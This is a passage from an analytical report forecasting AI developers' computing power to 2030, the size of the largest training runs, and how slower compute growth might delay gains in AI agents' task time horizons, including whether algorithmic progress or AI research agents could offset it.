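| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
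| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic is 18%, within the 15–20% range Epoch AI gave in May. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because both companies also use their chips for other things. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business.

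A rising share of the world's AI computing power is a temporary source of growth. OpenAI could grow at most ninefold this way, even if everyone else gave up their chips. The five developers together have about 38% of the total, so as a group they could grow only 2.6-fold. Beyond that, one of them can grow faster than the world only by taking computing power from another. This has happened once, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal adds a quarter to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and removes about half of what SpaceXAI had.

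The practical limit is probably well below 100%. Meta used about half of its AI chips for recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates. These systems choose the posts and advertisements that bring in most of its revenue, so Meta is unlikely to give up those chips to a rival. Companies outside the five use accelerators for open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), biology, robotics and many other purposes.

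The next table shows how much computing power a developer that starts with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would have in 2030. The shares are of all computing power sold. The 20% is Dean's figure for 2027, and the 40% is the most that one company could obtain, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study.

| Share in 2030 | Slowing path | Growth a year | 2.5-fold path | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
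| 9%, as in 2025 | 78 million | 2.1-fold | 170 million | 2.5-fold |
| 20% | 179 million | 2.5-fold | 391 million | 3.0-fold |
| 40% | 358 million | 2.9-fold | 781 million | 3.4-fold |

A developer whose share of the world's computing power reaches 20% has slightly more computing power on the slowing path than a developer whose share stays at 9% has on the 2.5-fold path. A company's share can therefore matter as much as the world total in a forecast about that company.

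### The largest training run

Only part of a developer's computing power goes into its largest training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs.

The size of a run in FLOP is

$$R = N \times f \times p \times u \times t$$

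where *N* is the developer's stock in H100-equivalents, *f* the fraction it gives to the run, *p* the peak speed of one H100, *u* the fraction of that speed the program reaches, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Dean expects training runs to take about 20% of the leader's computing in 2027 and assumes that programs reach 40% of peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. A million H100-equivalents would therefore perform 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

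With the compute it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have trained a model using about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though larger ones may well exist.

If a developer has 20% of the world's computing in 2030 and devotes 20% of that to one training run, the run could reach 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP on the slowing path and 5.3 × 10²⁹ on the 2.5-fold path. With a 9% share of the world's computing, it could reach 1.1 × 10²⁹ and 2.3 × 10²⁹. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 is therefore still feasible on the slowing path if the leading developer's share keeps rising to 20%. These four estimates halve if the run gets only 10% of the developer's computing.

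On the slowing path, such a run would use 36 million H100-equivalents and, at that year's average efficiency, about 12 gigawatts. Doubling the run's length would halve the power to 6 gigawatts. That is still more than the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed for a single campus, so the developer would probably have to train across several sites.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute used in the largest training run by multiplying investment in the largest cluster by hardware price-performance and by the length of the run. In the central case, that investment grows about 3-fold a year to $200 billion in 2030, and training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, that rate gives 10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030, about four times the slowing path's result for a developer with a 20% share.

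Training runs can't grow faster than the developer's stock of compute for long. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and runs grow 4.6-fold, runs that use 10% of the stock today will need all of it in under four years. Longer runs would postpone this a little. Epoch AI had a similar problem when the runs in its projection added up to an unreasonably high power demand in 2030, so it reduced its investment figures.

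Its cautious case already looks too low. In it, investment levels off at $30 billion for one cluster by 2030, but Epoch AI has since estimated the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion, including buildings.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct study of this question. It forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect the "time horizon" of AI agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

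Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* measures how much further better algorithms make that compute go. The second equation says that algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, *E*. The exponent *β* allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and *λ* sets how much extra experiments help. After some months, *A* settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then

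$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth rate of compute}$$

*γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since compute and the horizon both grew steadily for years, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute would then halve that of the horizon.

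They checked this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single *γ* of about 0.45 fitted all 30 data points well, which means that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. It covers only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

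Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 for the forecast, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The researchers applied the 2029–2030 growth rate to all later years.

| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
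| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown. The last row uses a version of the model in which *γ* falls as compute grows. This version fits the two model families slightly better, so the shorter delays could easily be too optimistic.

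OpenAI's compute and the horizon have grown at nearly the same rate. If that held on the paths above, the horizon would double every nine months for a developer whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and every eleven months for one on the slowing path with a constant share.

The calendar dates in the study are already doubtful. In January 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, much faster than every seven months. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year over that period, only a little faster than before, so compute growth alone can't explain the speed-up. The ratio between compute growth and time-horizon growth may be less stable than the model requires.

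### Whether better algorithms would make up the difference

The main objection to worrying about compute growth is that algorithms improve faster than hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of about 3.5 from their own data, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. The 2.5-fold path ends in 2030 with 2.2 times as much computing as the slowing path. If algorithms improve only 3-fold a year, they make up that difference in less than nine months.

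But algorithms may improve more slowly if compute grows more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many of the gains depend on scale. Better algorithms raised efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands for developers who kept increasing their compute, while smaller developers gained about as much from them as from better hardware. If most innovations help only in large training runs, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

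If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, a developer on the slowing path would be about five months behind one on the 2.5-fold path by the end of 2030, assuming both have the same share of the world's computing. If algorithmic progress instead depends entirely on experiment compute, with *λ*/*β* at 0.95, a value that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, the delay grows to about 16 months. The gap in effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms) grows from 2.2-fold to 4.6-fold. Both delays are much shorter than those in the study, largely because this comparison stops at 2030, while the study's slowdown continues into the 2030s.

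There is also evidence against such a strong dependence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. On the slowing path, researchers would still have many times more compute for experiments in 2030 than in 2025, which is far from a tight cap. But the paper's result is about whether researchers could have found a given improvement with less compute, and more compute may still help them find improvements faster.

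AI systems could also take over some of the research. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out of their main model, which rules out rapid progress from software alone. In a variant that includes human researchers, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. In this variant, research labour would have to grow nearly 4-fold a year to offset a fall in annual compute growth from 3.3-fold to the slowing path's 2.1-fold.

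Human hiring won't reach that rate, but growth in AI agents might. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. But spending on agents is a poor measure of how much research they do, and the agents also need accelerators. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* traces this dispute to whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones. If they do, agents can make progress with many experiments that use little compute. If the important improvements show their value only at large scale, additional researchers, whether human or AI, will still have to wait for chips.
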